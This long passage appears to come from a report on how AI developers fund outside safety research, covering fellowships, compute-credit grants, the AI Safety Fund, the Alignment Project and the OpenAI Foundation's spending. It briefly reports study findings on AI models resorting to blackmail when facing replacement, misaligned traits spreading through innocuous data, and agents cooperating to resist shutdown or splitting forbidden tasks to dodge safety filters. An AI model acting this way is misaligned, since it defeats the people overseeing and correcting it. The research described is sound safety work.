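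Some of OpenAI's priority areas, such as overseeing AI agents and preventing severe misuse, are relevant to existential risk, but others, such as ethics and privacy, mostly are not. According to Exame, candidates who passed the first stage took technical tests and interviewed with prospective mentors. Fellows can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes as a nonprofit that supports AI safety research. They get credits for OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems, and OpenAI expects each of them to produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset.

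OpenAI has not said how many fellows it would take, so outsiders can't work out the programme's cost. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* pointed out that the announcement came hours after The New Yorker reported on the dissolution of OpenAI's safety teams. A fellowship takes longer than that to organise, so the article is very unlikely to have caused the programme, though it may have affected when OpenAI announced it.

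Anthropic's programme has a longer record. The company says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and that over 65 percent of them have published work from the fellowship. They have studied subjects such as interpretability, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the result. In one project, fellows put 16 leading models from several developers into simulated companies and gave them access to sensitive emails. When a model faced replacement, or its goals conflicted with the company's, it sometimes resorted to blackmail. In another, a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers picked up the preference, even though the numbers never referred to owls. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way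 if both models shared the same base model.

Over 35 percent of past fellows went on to work full time at Anthropic. For 200 fellows, that would be about 70 hires. Both this rate and the publication rate seem to have fallen as the programme grew. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, a copy of an earlier version of the company's page, gave first-cohort figures of over 80 percent for papers and over 40 percent for hires. Some of the drop in papers may be because recent fellows haven't had time to publish.

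Recruitment is clearly one of the aims. Anthropic lists interest in a full-time job among the signs of a good candidate, along with a wish to reduce catastrophic risks. Based on the totals in the table, 200 fellows would have cost about $24 million, or roughly $340,000 for each person hired, not counting the mentors' time. That is a lot for a recruitment scheme, but Anthropic also got several months of research from every fellow, including those it didn't hire. The choice of research topics is better evidence of concern than the money. A company that only wanted to assess engineers could have given them work with more obvious commercial value than training models to misbehave.

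### Whether a mentored fellow is external

Neither company employs its fellows, so they are external researchers in the ordinary sense. But employment is a weak test, because a company can direct the work of people it doesn't employ.

At Anthropic, mentors "pitch" project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with the mentor. In the pilot, fellows had weekly research meetings with company staff. The work has to fit the company's research priorities, which is reasonable for a training programme but makes some questions hard to study. A fellow who wanted to investigate whether Anthropic's safety policy is adequate would first need to find someone at Anthropic willing to supervise the project.

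The company can also use the results directly in its products. One fellow helped to develop a way of blocking whole classes of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic calls the work a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections it applies to models that might help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. The work may well have reduced the risk of a catastrophe, but Anthropic would otherwise have needed its own staff to do it.

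There is also a good case in the program's favor. According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice for its students, fellows mainly use external infrastructure, such as open-source models and public interfaces. Other researchers can therefore repeat much of the work. Fellows have also released public tools, including one for tracing the internal steps a model takes before it answers. The blackmail study was also unflattering to the industry, including Anthropic.

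On balance, the companies direct the research that outside fellows carry out. The fellowships bring people into the field and produce useful public results, but they provide little independent scrutiny of the companies that run them. Totals of developers' spending on outside research should list them separately from awards like the Fast Grants, whose recipients proposed their own projects. Fellows also don't decide what happens to their findings. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* notes that fellows typically have no authority over product releases, and that OpenAI gave no details of how it would use the results in product decisions.

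### Awards paid in computing power

Modern AI research often needs more computing than a university can afford. Developers can help with in-kind support, which means giving resources they already have, such as computing, credits, access or staff time, instead of cash.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning (further training) models. The grants support research on the safety of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A bad actor can fine-tune such a model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. The suggested topics include safeguards that survive such tampering, filters that remove hazardous material from training data, and the tendency of narrow training to cause bad behaviour in unrelated areas. These are good topics, and a fine-tuning service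 is a sensible tool for studying them.

Credits can't pay a student's salary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interactivity Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* provide for cash grants of $100,000, though that programme has nothing to do with existential risk. A safety researcher awarded credits gets at most half that amount, all of it in the awarding company's own product.

NVIDIA's donation is far larger. On October 14, 2026, it promised British researchers $50 million worth of computing a year for five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it will go to the wider research community. Part will support Imperial College London and two university-led laboratories: BOLD, led by Oxford, and SOFAIR, led by University College London. Some of their work goes beyond safety research in a narrow sense. SOFAIR, for example, is exploring new open-source AI designs and easier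 ways to build AI, which could make AI more capable as well as safer.

The donation is still a pledge. When NVIDIA announced it, the company had not yet chosen the providers or settled the technical design or commercial terms. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* reported that Jensen Huang, the chief executive who announced the donation, resigned on November 12 over personal conduct. Nothing suggests that NVIDIA will withdraw, but the next chief executive will be responsible for almost all of the five-year pledge.

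### What a credit costs the giver

Companies usually value credits at the price a customer would pay. Thinking Machines counts its $50,000 "at current rates", and NVIDIA describes its donation as "valued at" $250 million. A researcher can estimate from that price how much computing the award will buy, but not what the company gave up.

Computing credits can cost a company much less than their face value. Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, so each dollar of sales cost about 15 cents to serve. But Anthropic also told investors that customers want more computing than it can supply, so the cost to Anthropic of $100 in credits depends on whether it has capacity to spare.

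| What happens to the credits | Approximate cost of $100 in credits |
|---|---|
| The researcher never uses them | $0 |
| The researcher uses spare capacity | $15 or less |
| The researcher displaces a paying customer | $100 |

The first row matters because credits often expire. Thinking Machines' credits last twelve months, so a project that starts late or fails may leave many of them unspent, although the full amount will still appear in the announcement. The 15 cents is Anthropic's average, and other companies' costs will differ.

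NVIDIA's cost is harder to estimate because it will fund the computing through British cloud companies that use its chips. It kept 74.8 percent of its revenue as gross profit in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. If it could provide the computing at the same margin, $50 million worth would cost it about $12.6 million. If it pays the cloud companies the full price, it spends $50 million but may recover some of that through hardware sales. For example, if the cloud companies spent half of the money on NVIDIA hardware that they would not otherwise have bought, NVIDIA would earn about $19 million in gross profit, and its net cost would be about $31 million. Until the company publishes the terms, anything from about $13 million to $50 million a year is plausible. Even $50 million is slightly less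 than NVIDIA's revenue in an average hour of that quarter.

If NVIDIA can give researchers $50 million worth of computing at a cost of $13 million, that is efficient philanthropy. But the argument that donations signal commitment depends on what the giver sacrifices, so anyone judging the company's commitment should start from the $13 million.

Credits also make announcements harder to compare. In another programme outside existential risk, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* promised $1 million in funding and up to $1 million in credits for its models. A reader could fairly call that a $1 million programme or a $2 million one. The fellowships raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since about half of what a fellow receives is a computing budget. The company pays cash if the fellow spends that budget with other suppliers, but its cost may be much lower if the fellow uses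 the company's own models.

### How credits steer the research

Unlike cash, which a researcher can spend on whatever the project needs, credits work only with the giver's product. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* describes the company's general programme, which awards research grants starting at $5,000 to projects that use Tinker. A team that accepts one will write its code for Tinker and train its students on it, and may well pay for it once the credits run out. NVIDIA's donation has a similar commercial side. The company expects the research to include work with two of its products, OpenShell, a secure environment for running AI agents, and Sentry, a reference design. British universities would be using NVIDIA's computing to test and improve its safety tools.

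Credits also influence which questions researchers ask. Someone with $50,000 in fine-tuning credits will look for a question that fine-tuning can answer. A mathematician working on whether an AI system could ever be provably safe, or a lawyer studying how a government might stop a dangerous training run, gains little from them. If credits made up a large part of funding, the field would shift towards experiments on existing models.

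This is a modest worry for now, because philanthropists supply most of the money and give it in cash. Much of the best alignment research is experimental, and a lack of computing does hold it back. Research can also depend only slightly on the product of the company that supports it. Open-weight models can be used outside Tinker, so a method for making them harder to tamper with should be useful to people who have never paid Thinking Machines anything.

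### The other large developers

*Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (June 2026) announced Google DeepMind's clearest recent offer, a joint funding call worth up to $10 million for research on the dangers that arise when large numbers of AI agents interact. Its partners are Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, depending on the tier, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*.

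The $10 million is a shared total, so Google can't take credit for all of it, but the company does seem to have strongly influenced the fund's subject. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* names three papers that inspired the call, and the first is Google DeepMind's "Distributional AGI Safety". Google also places students and fellows in its research teams for several months at a time. Campus Technology notes that these placements cover AI in general and that Google doesn't always present them as alignment research.

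Meta and Microsoft pay for outside work through academic partnerships, grants and residencies, often on "responsible AI" and reliability. Those labels can include some research on existential risk, but they mostly refer to other problems. xAI appears to offer nothing comparable. Microsoft's most relevant support is probably its contribution to the Alignment Project, which a government institute runs.

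## Company money distributed by industry, government and charitable bodies

When a company gives to a fund like the Alignment Project, the competition is run by an intermediary, a body that receives company money and chooses or administers the grants. The OpenAI Foundation is not an intermediary in this sense, because it gives away its own wealth. Every grant requires someone to set the topics, judge the proposals, sign the contract and decide whether to release the next payment. A company can hand over some of these jobs and keep others.

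Setting the topics may matter most, because reviewers can pick only from the proposals that a call attracts. If a call asks for tests of chatbots, even an independent panel will fund tests of chatbots. The contract matters later, once a researcher has hired staff and may have found unwelcome results.

A gift made through an intermediary should be better evidence that a company is concerned about existential risk. A company that doesn't pick the researchers meets fewer potential recruits and can't require anyone to use its products. It gets less in return for its money, so an unconcerned company has less reason to make the same gift. The size of this effect depends on which tasks the company actually leaves to the intermediary.

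### The AI Safety Fund under Meridian

The four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum shared the cost of the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic donors. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences (Eric Schmidt's science charity) and Jaan Tallinn. Nobody has published a breakdown of the fund's total of more than $10 million.

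The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran the fund for the companies at first and began making grants in April 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes the recipients as "solicited grantees", so the fund approached researchers instead of holding an open competition. The grantees were to develop ways of measuring what the most advanced models can do and how dangerous they are, including red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

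The fund would pay only for research on deployed versions of state-of-the-art, general-purpose models. This limit is reasonable because outsiders can get access to deployed models and the results concern systems that people are using. But developers normally test a new model internally before selling it, and if an AI system escaped human control, it might do so during that period. The limit also excludes mathematical work on systems that nobody has built yet, and probably most experiments on small models that researchers train to misbehave.

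At least two early grants produced useful tests of AI models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* (June 2025), the nonprofit SecureBio built a 322-question test of how well a model can troubleshoot practical virology, with many questions using original photographs and microscope images. Nemesys Insights, a research firm, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. Such tests help a developer judge whether its model could assist someone in making a biological weapon.

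Every large developer needs tests like these, so the fund looks like rivals splitting the cost of a public good. Their contributions are decent evidence that the companies want to know how dangerous their models are in biology. They are weaker evidence of sacrifice, because a company that commissioned the same test by itself, for its own model, would be buying a service.

### Open calls and a promise of independence

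Meridian opened the second round to all applicants. In November, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity, a request for proposals, offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. The same range applied to cybersecurity. In December, the fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents offered up to $500,000.

The agent call kept the rule about deployed models, but the biosecurity call relaxed it and also let applicants study biodesign tools, specialised programs for designing things such as proteins. Meridian still linked to the Frontier Model Forum's definition of a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. The companies' industry body thus helped define the field of study, although an outsider ran the competition.

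Both calls promised that the fund was independent of its funders and that applicants who criticised those funders could still win. Meridian also had a conflict-of-interest policy and published its criteria, which included feasibility, relevance to frontier models and plans for peer review. With an applicant's permission, it might pass a strong proposal on to other philanthropists, who might fund it if Meridian could not.

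The promise to critics was valuable but narrow, because the calls invited only technical research. Someone who distrusted OpenAI could win money to test its models for dangerous biological knowledge, but not to study whether the company was keeping its safety promises.

### The companies take over the fund

In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum began managing the fund directly. Nothing suggests the companies wanted this, but the change put their own industry body in charge of money meant for independent research on their models.

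On December 11, 2025, the Frontier Model Forum named 11 new grantees, which had received more than $5 million in total, an average of at least $450,000 each. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says "a rigorous review process" picked them from over 100 proposals, but does not name the reviewers or repeat the promise about critics. The deadlines for the biosecurity and agent calls had passed in January, five months before Meridian announced its closure, so Meridian may have chosen some or all of the grantees.

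The table sorts the 11 by the risk they study, judging from the titles of their projects.

| Risk | Grantees | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | California Institute of Technology, Faculty AI, FutureHouse, SecureBio | Detecting disguised protein threats; automated red-teaming; benchmarks for experimental design; agents that carry out tasks enabling large-scale harm |
| Cyberattacks | Morgan State University, Nemesys Insights, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | People's performance with and without AI tools; a benchmark and a study of how much AI helps people; agents that operate computers |
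| Misuse in general | FAR.AI | The gap between models' safety and what adversaries can get from them |
| Loss of control over agents | Apollo Research, Institute for Decentralized AI, University of Toronto | Monitors for scheming; oversight of networks of agents; how agents punish one another |

A few of these placements are guesses. For example, FutureHouse builds AI for biology, so its benchmarks probably belong in the first row, though the title doesn't mention biology.

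Eight of the 11 projects concern people misusing AI, and only Apollo's is plainly about an AI deceiving its operators. Apollo's monitors are meant to detect "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals its operators would reject, from the system's outward behaviour alone. Morgan State's comparison of people working with and without AI tools has a much looser connection to existential risk, so the $5 million is an upper limit on spending on the subject in this round. Judging by their titles, only the Apollo, Caltech and Institute for Decentralized AI projects aim to build a defence. The others measure or analyse a danger, which is unsurprising because the companies created the fund partly to standardise testing.

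The Forum also partnered with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, to fund a study in which novices attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure, some with the help of a leading AI model and some with only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and security experts reviews the results and decides when to release them, which shows that the companies' body can hand over an important decision when it wants to.

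The Forum plans to spend the rest of the AI Safety Fund's money on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent bottlenecks, and the Forum itself will presumably decide what counts as a bottleneck.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first backers. The others were mostly public agencies and charitable funders, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation, and Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, and three private or charitable funders joined in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports £12 million in additional money and a new total of £27 million.

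That announcement also named the first 60 winners. The Institute had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million, and £27 million across 60 projects averages £450,000 each.

Applicants to the Alignment Project first sent in a short outline. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that "research sponsors" scored the outlines for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. They then spent several weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. Because this might make sponsors advocates for those proposals, they did not sit on the panel that assessed the full applications. A selection board made the final decisions.

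The Institute also chose the research topics, which were broad. It asked how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, and how to design systems that would not attempt them. Neither question limits researchers to models already on sale. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the theory of incentives to study how to control advanced AI. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict.

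LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, won a grant for a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI agents, so a company that wanted research for its own products would have been unlikely to choose this project. The award is a good sign that commercial interests did not dominate the selection.

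The Alignment Project would be a better sign of AI companies' commitment if outsiders knew whose money paid for the research. Terms for the £27 million varied somewhat by funder. The UK AI Security Institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and up to two years for the programme in general. Only some backers would consider applications from companies, and private investors could take a stake in a business instead of giving it a grant. The Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, written for the first round, allowed every funder to review applications and score them by its own criteria. Anthropic or Amazon could therefore have looked for projects that suited it, but there is no public record of whether either did.

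### OpenAI's contribution

OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which is 21 percent of the fund and nearly half of the money added in February. According to Business Today, OpenAI announced the grant on February 19, a day before the government's announcement. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money "does not create a new program or selection process, nor influence the existing process", but only lets the Institute fund more of the projects that reviewers had already approved. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps administer the grant.

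The dates support OpenAI's statement. Applications closed on September 10, 2025, and the Institute planned to tell applicants its decisions by November 19, three months before OpenAI announced its grant. At the average award, £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects. OpenAI's money probably affected how many projects the Institute could fund and had little or no effect on their ranking. However, the statement covers only the round then under way. If the Institute kept the rule that lets each funder score applications, OpenAI could score them in a later round.

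OpenAI also explained why it wanted others to choose the research to fund. It argued that companies have an advantage in research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing, but that today's methods may stop working as AI advances, so somebody should explore ideas that fit no company's plans. If OpenAI's leaders believe this, it makes sense to let others choose, because the company's own researchers would tend to favour work that resembles theirs.

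This grant is better evidence of concern about existential risk than most of the company programmes described so far. OpenAI published the amount, let a government institute choose the projects and funded subjects, such as complexity theory, that have little immediate commercial use. But the sum is small enough that a company interested only in its reputation might have given it.

OpenAI also got favourable publicity from a government. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a press release the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology issued as an international AI summit in India was ending, quoted two ministers. One, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption". The British government wants people to use AI, so it had its own reason to present the companies favourably. The headline also named Microsoft,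 although the release gave no figure for Microsoft's contribution.

### Who can stop an Alignment Project grant

A researcher who wins a grant from the British government's share of the money signs a contract with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which can end it quite easily. Under the model contract DSIT published for the project, the department pays each month for work the recipient has already done and bills the recipient has already paid. It reviews each grant monthly and can then cut the amount, change the performance measures or terminate the grant. Either side can also end the contract without giving a reason, on 30 working days' notice.

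The department can suspend payment or demand its money back if a recipient breaks the terms, fails to make satisfactory progress in the department's opinion, or accepts money from another funder whose activities are likely to bring the department into disrepute. A recipient must also ask permission before accepting anyone else's contribution to the project.

These terms would be alarming if a developer imposed them on a laboratory studying its models, but they are less surprising from a government, which has to account for public money. They give the department, not OpenAI or Microsoft, the power to stop a project. However, the model contract covers only projects the department funds. Other backers may use different agreements, so a project supported by a company could be subject to that company's terms.

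In February 2026 both the Institute and the department promised a second round of the programme for that summer. By August the programme's page, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, carried a notice that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. The Institute expects to offer other academic grants but gave no reason for the change. According to the same page, the first round had awarded over £27 million, the whole of the announced fund. A second round would therefore have needed new money, and none of the companies appears to have announced any.

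### The multi-agent safety call

A developer has a more direct role in the $10 million funding call that Google DeepMind announced in June 2026. Google DeepMind, Google.org and their three partners issued the call together, and Schmidt Sciences handles the operations. But according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the supporting parties will consider the applications, and whichever of them funds a project may attach its own conditions to the award. Google therefore seems to have a say in who receives funding.

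The funders also set the topics. Applicants to the call are to develop ideas from papers by three of the five organisations: Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation (a charity) and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* divides the subject into four parts: realistic test environments, the science of how networks of agents behave, the infrastructure agents use to deal with one another, and methods of oversight.

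Some of this is clearly relevant to existential risk. The funders want tests of whether groups of agents would cooperate to resist shutdown, or split up a forbidden task so that no safety filter checks all of it. Other topics, such as settling disputes between agents, are closer to ordinary engineering.

Google could gain from parts of the agenda. The funders asked for work that tests and strengthens existing infrastructure, arguing that replacements for established systems rarely catch on. Their call mentions A2A, a protocol for communication between agents that Google introduced in 2025. This priority is reasonable if millions of agents will use such protocols, but Google would benefit if outside researchers made its protocol safer. The funders also excluded research on "agentic inequality and power concentration", which includes who gets to deploy the most capable agents. They described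 this as a separate agenda, which is reasonable for a technical programme, but a company of Google's size might also not welcome research on it.

One criterion, "philanthropic fit", works against commercial capture by requiring applicants to show that some failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves. If reviewers apply this strictly, they will turn down research that Google would have done anyway. Businesses can be partners in a project but can't lead it.

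Winners may not be guaranteed money for the whole project. Projects last one or two years, but Schmidt Sciences funds large multi-year work through one-year gifts, and a team gets the next gift only if its progress and other factors justify it. That can make it hard to hire a postdoctoral researcher for two years. Schmidt Sciences will pay further in advance if the law or a university's rules require it. Each funder can set its own terms, so Google's could be different.

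Google DeepMind expected to announce the winners in autumn 2026, but no list seems to have appeared by early December. Until one does, the $10 million is an upper limit on future grants, and outsiders can judge only the programme's design.

### How much control the companies keep

The table shows who holds the main powers in each programme. The AI Safety Fund has two rows because control of it changed hands.

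| Programme | Who chooses topics | Who chooses grantees | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, to June 2025 | Meridian, within a focus on frontier models | Meridian | Meridian |
| AI Safety Fund, since June 2025 | Frontier Model Forum | Probably the Forum; reviewers of the December 2025 round not named | Frontier Model Forum |
| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute | A selection board, after an independent panel; funders may add their own scores | The British government for projects it funds; possibly other backers for theirs |
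| Multi-agent safety call | The five organisations behind it | The funders jointly | Whichever funder pays for the project |

The companies have the least control over the Alignment Project and the most over the AI Safety Fund as it now stands. Google's control over the multi-agent call falls between the two, because it has to reach agreement with partners that have their own money and research agendas.

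Whatever a contract says, a donor can decline to give again, so an administrator who hopes for another donation has a reason to avoid grants that would embarrass the donor, even without being told to. The British government is less exposed to this pressure than the AI Safety Fund was under Meridian, because it has taxpayers' money and many other partners. But its AI Security Institute also advertises "priority access to top models", which only the developers can provide. The institute would have reason to stay on good terms with them even if they gave its grant programme nothing.

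Intermediaries also make it harder to see what each company has paid. Companies made nine contributions to these three programmes, counting Google DeepMind and Google.org as one. The funders' announcements give an amount for only one of them, OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project. A company that gave $100,000 could appear in the same list of backers as one that gave $5 million.

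## Giving financed by shares in the AI companies

The largest sums promised from AI wealth are still mostly shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, owned by charities, founders and employees. Before the shares can fund research, their owners have to sell them or give them to a charity that will, and someone then has to decide how much to spend each year and on what. Shares in private companies are hard to sell, and when a company lists on a stock exchange, its employees usually have to wait some months before selling.

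A research field's annual funding then depends on the value of the shares, the fraction of that value the owner spends each year, and the fraction of the spending that goes to the field. A foundation with $100 billion of stock that spent 1 percent a year, and a tenth of that on existential risk, would provide the field with $100 million a year. If the company's value halved, the grants would fall to $50 million unless the foundation spent faster. But the owner controls both fractions, and raising the spending rate from 1 to 5 percent would increase the grants far more than a doubling of the share price would.

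### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 percent of the for-profit company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. By the end of the year the foundation's holding was worth about $167 billion, more than any other American charity has. That figure, which includes rights to $26.8 billion of shares, comes from a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

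The OpenAI Foundation owns only 26 percent of the company, but OpenAI's agreement with regulators left the nonprofit's board in charge of the business, as Beaty (2026) reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*. According to the foundation, a committee of its board governs safety and security practices across OpenAI, including the company. The foundation therefore has a power that no outside philanthropist has. It could reduce existential risk without making any grants, by insisting that OpenAI be more careful.

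In January 2026 the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI shared all but one board member, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The overlap shrank slightly in September, when Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and its safety committee. He attends the company's board as a nonvoting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

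The size of the stake is poor evidence of the company's generosity. The nonprofit already controlled the business, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the restructuring and attached conditions to it. The stake therefore looks more like a settlement than a gift. The directors' real choices are how fast to spend the money and on what.

Most large American foundations must pay out 5 percent of their assets each year, but the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so the rule does not apply to it. Five percent of its $167 billion in assets would be about $8.4 billion a year. Selling that much OpenAI stock every year might be difficult, but the foundation's giving is far too small for that to be the obstacle.

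### From $25 billion to actual grants

When OpenAI's restructuring closed, its foundation promised $25 billion for health and "technical solutions to AI resilience", but gave no timetable. It gave away about $41 million in 2025. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion within a year. At $1 billion a year, giving away the full $25 billion would take 25 years. The foundation also hired staff to distribute the money. Observer reported that Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, would lead the AI resilience programme.

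By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion of grant commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The foundation kept its March promise about four months early if the promise referred to commitments, but if it referred to payments, most of the money may still be unpaid.

Outside research on existential risk can expect only a small part of this. The table lists the main amounts the foundation announced in 2026.

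| Programme | Announced | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life Sciences and Curing Diseases, first grants | April | $100M | Mainly Alzheimer's disease |
| Jobs and Economic Futures | May | $250M | AI's effects on workers and economies |
| AI Resilience | June | More than $130M | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI model safety, young people |
| Public Data for Health | September | More than $125M | Scientific datasets |
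| People-First AI Fund | October | $50M | Community nonprofits |

The jobs figure comes from a Russian report, The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников*, and covers partnerships and the foundation's own projects as well as grants. Only the AI Resilience programme has much to do with existential risk. Its $130 million is about a fifth of the table's $655 million total and 13 percent of the $1 billion in approved commitments. The table leaves about $345 million of that billion unexplained, so the foundation may have added to the programme since June.

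Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, promised in June to publish details of the resilience grants soon and described the programme's four areas:

- Biosecurity covers engineered pandemics. The foundation prefers defences that work against any pathogen, such as cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and early detection of outbreaks.
- Cybersecurity is mainly about protecting important organisations that can't afford good defences.
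- AI model safety means keeping control of the models themselves, including models that deceive people or pursue goals nobody gave them. Zaremba wants independent bodies to evaluate models, public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely, and more alignment research.
- The work on young people concerns how AI affects their learning, development and relationships.

Model safety clearly counts as research on existential risk, and so does much of the biosecurity work, although buying air filters isn't research. Cybersecurity partly counts, and the work on young people does not. The foundation has not published how it divided the money, so model safety could have received between almost nothing and nearly all of the $130 million. An equal split among the four areas would give it about $33 million, or 3 percent of the $1 billion.

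The foundation has been more open about its other programmes. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced all 163 recipients of the community grants, and Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026) named several projects that will receive health money. In late November the foundation's news page listed both announcements but still no resilience grantees. The reason may be innocent, such as unsigned contracts or a wish to keep some biosecurity work quiet. But until the foundation names the recipients, outsiders can't tell whether it is paying for independent scrutiny of OpenAI or for subjects less awkward for the company.

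### The argument over independence

Most of the foundation's public critics work on civil rights, labour or poverty in California, not on existential risk. Eyes on OpenAI is a coalition of more than 60 organisations. One of its leaders, Orson Aguilar, asked the Chronicle whether the foundation was a real one or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Altman is OpenAI's chief executive. Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, called the foundation a glorified corporate social responsibility programme, however much it spends.

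The critics' best precedent is from the 1990s, when California let nonprofit health insurers become for-profit companies only after they had permanently set aside their charitable assets. Those deals created separate institutions with their own governance, such as the California Endowment. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation argues that OpenAI's restructuring preserved the charitable assets on paper but left them tied to the company through its leadership, governance and finances.

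Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both OpenAI and its foundation, argued that the tie helps the charity, because the more OpenAI succeeds, the more the foundation's stake will be worth and the more it can give away. The arithmetic is correct, and the foundation would have missed a large gain if it had sold the stake in October 2025. But the share price has had little to do with how much the foundation gives to resilience. If its holding lost 90 percent of its value, it would still be worth $16.7 billion, more than a hundred times the $130 million. The foundation's spending is low because its directors have not yet chosen to spend more, or have not yet built an organisation that could do so sensibly.

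Taylor's argument also does not resolve the conflict of interest. Suppose a researcher with a foundation grant found a flaw in OpenAI's newest model, and the news took 1 percent off the company's value. The foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, or 13 times its entire announced resilience programme. Directors who care about safety might still welcome the finding, but they also sit on the board of the company that sells the model, and they would decide whether to fund the researcher again.

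Grantees have not necessarily had to stop criticising OpenAI. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition and still received $450,000 from the foundation. Its director said the grant came with no unusual limits on advocacy, and PICO planned to keep campaigning. But during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the internal communications of several other nonprofits critical of it, including some coalition members, to look for ties to him. A company is entitled to seek evidence in a lawsuit, but a small charity that receives a subpoena may well hesitate to criticise the company again.

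### The Danish comparison

Defenders of the arrangement can point to the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, a major funder of research. It controls the maker of Ozempic and spends its share of the profits on science and global health. Foundations that control companies are more common in Europe than in the United States.

According to the Chronicle, critics stress that the Danish foundation differs in having a fully independent board and long-established habits of openness and of making large, predictable grants every year. The difference in board independence is less clear than the other. The foundation's chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chairman of Novo Nordisk in November 2025, so the Danish boards are not completely separate either.

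Novo Nordisk has been profitable for decades and pays dividends, so its foundation can make grants without selling shares. The OpenAI Foundation had only about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025, less than it gave away that year, and it can't count on dividends from a company that is still spending heavily to grow. To give billions a year, it will probably have to sell stock or persuade the company to provide cash.

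### Anthropic's fund

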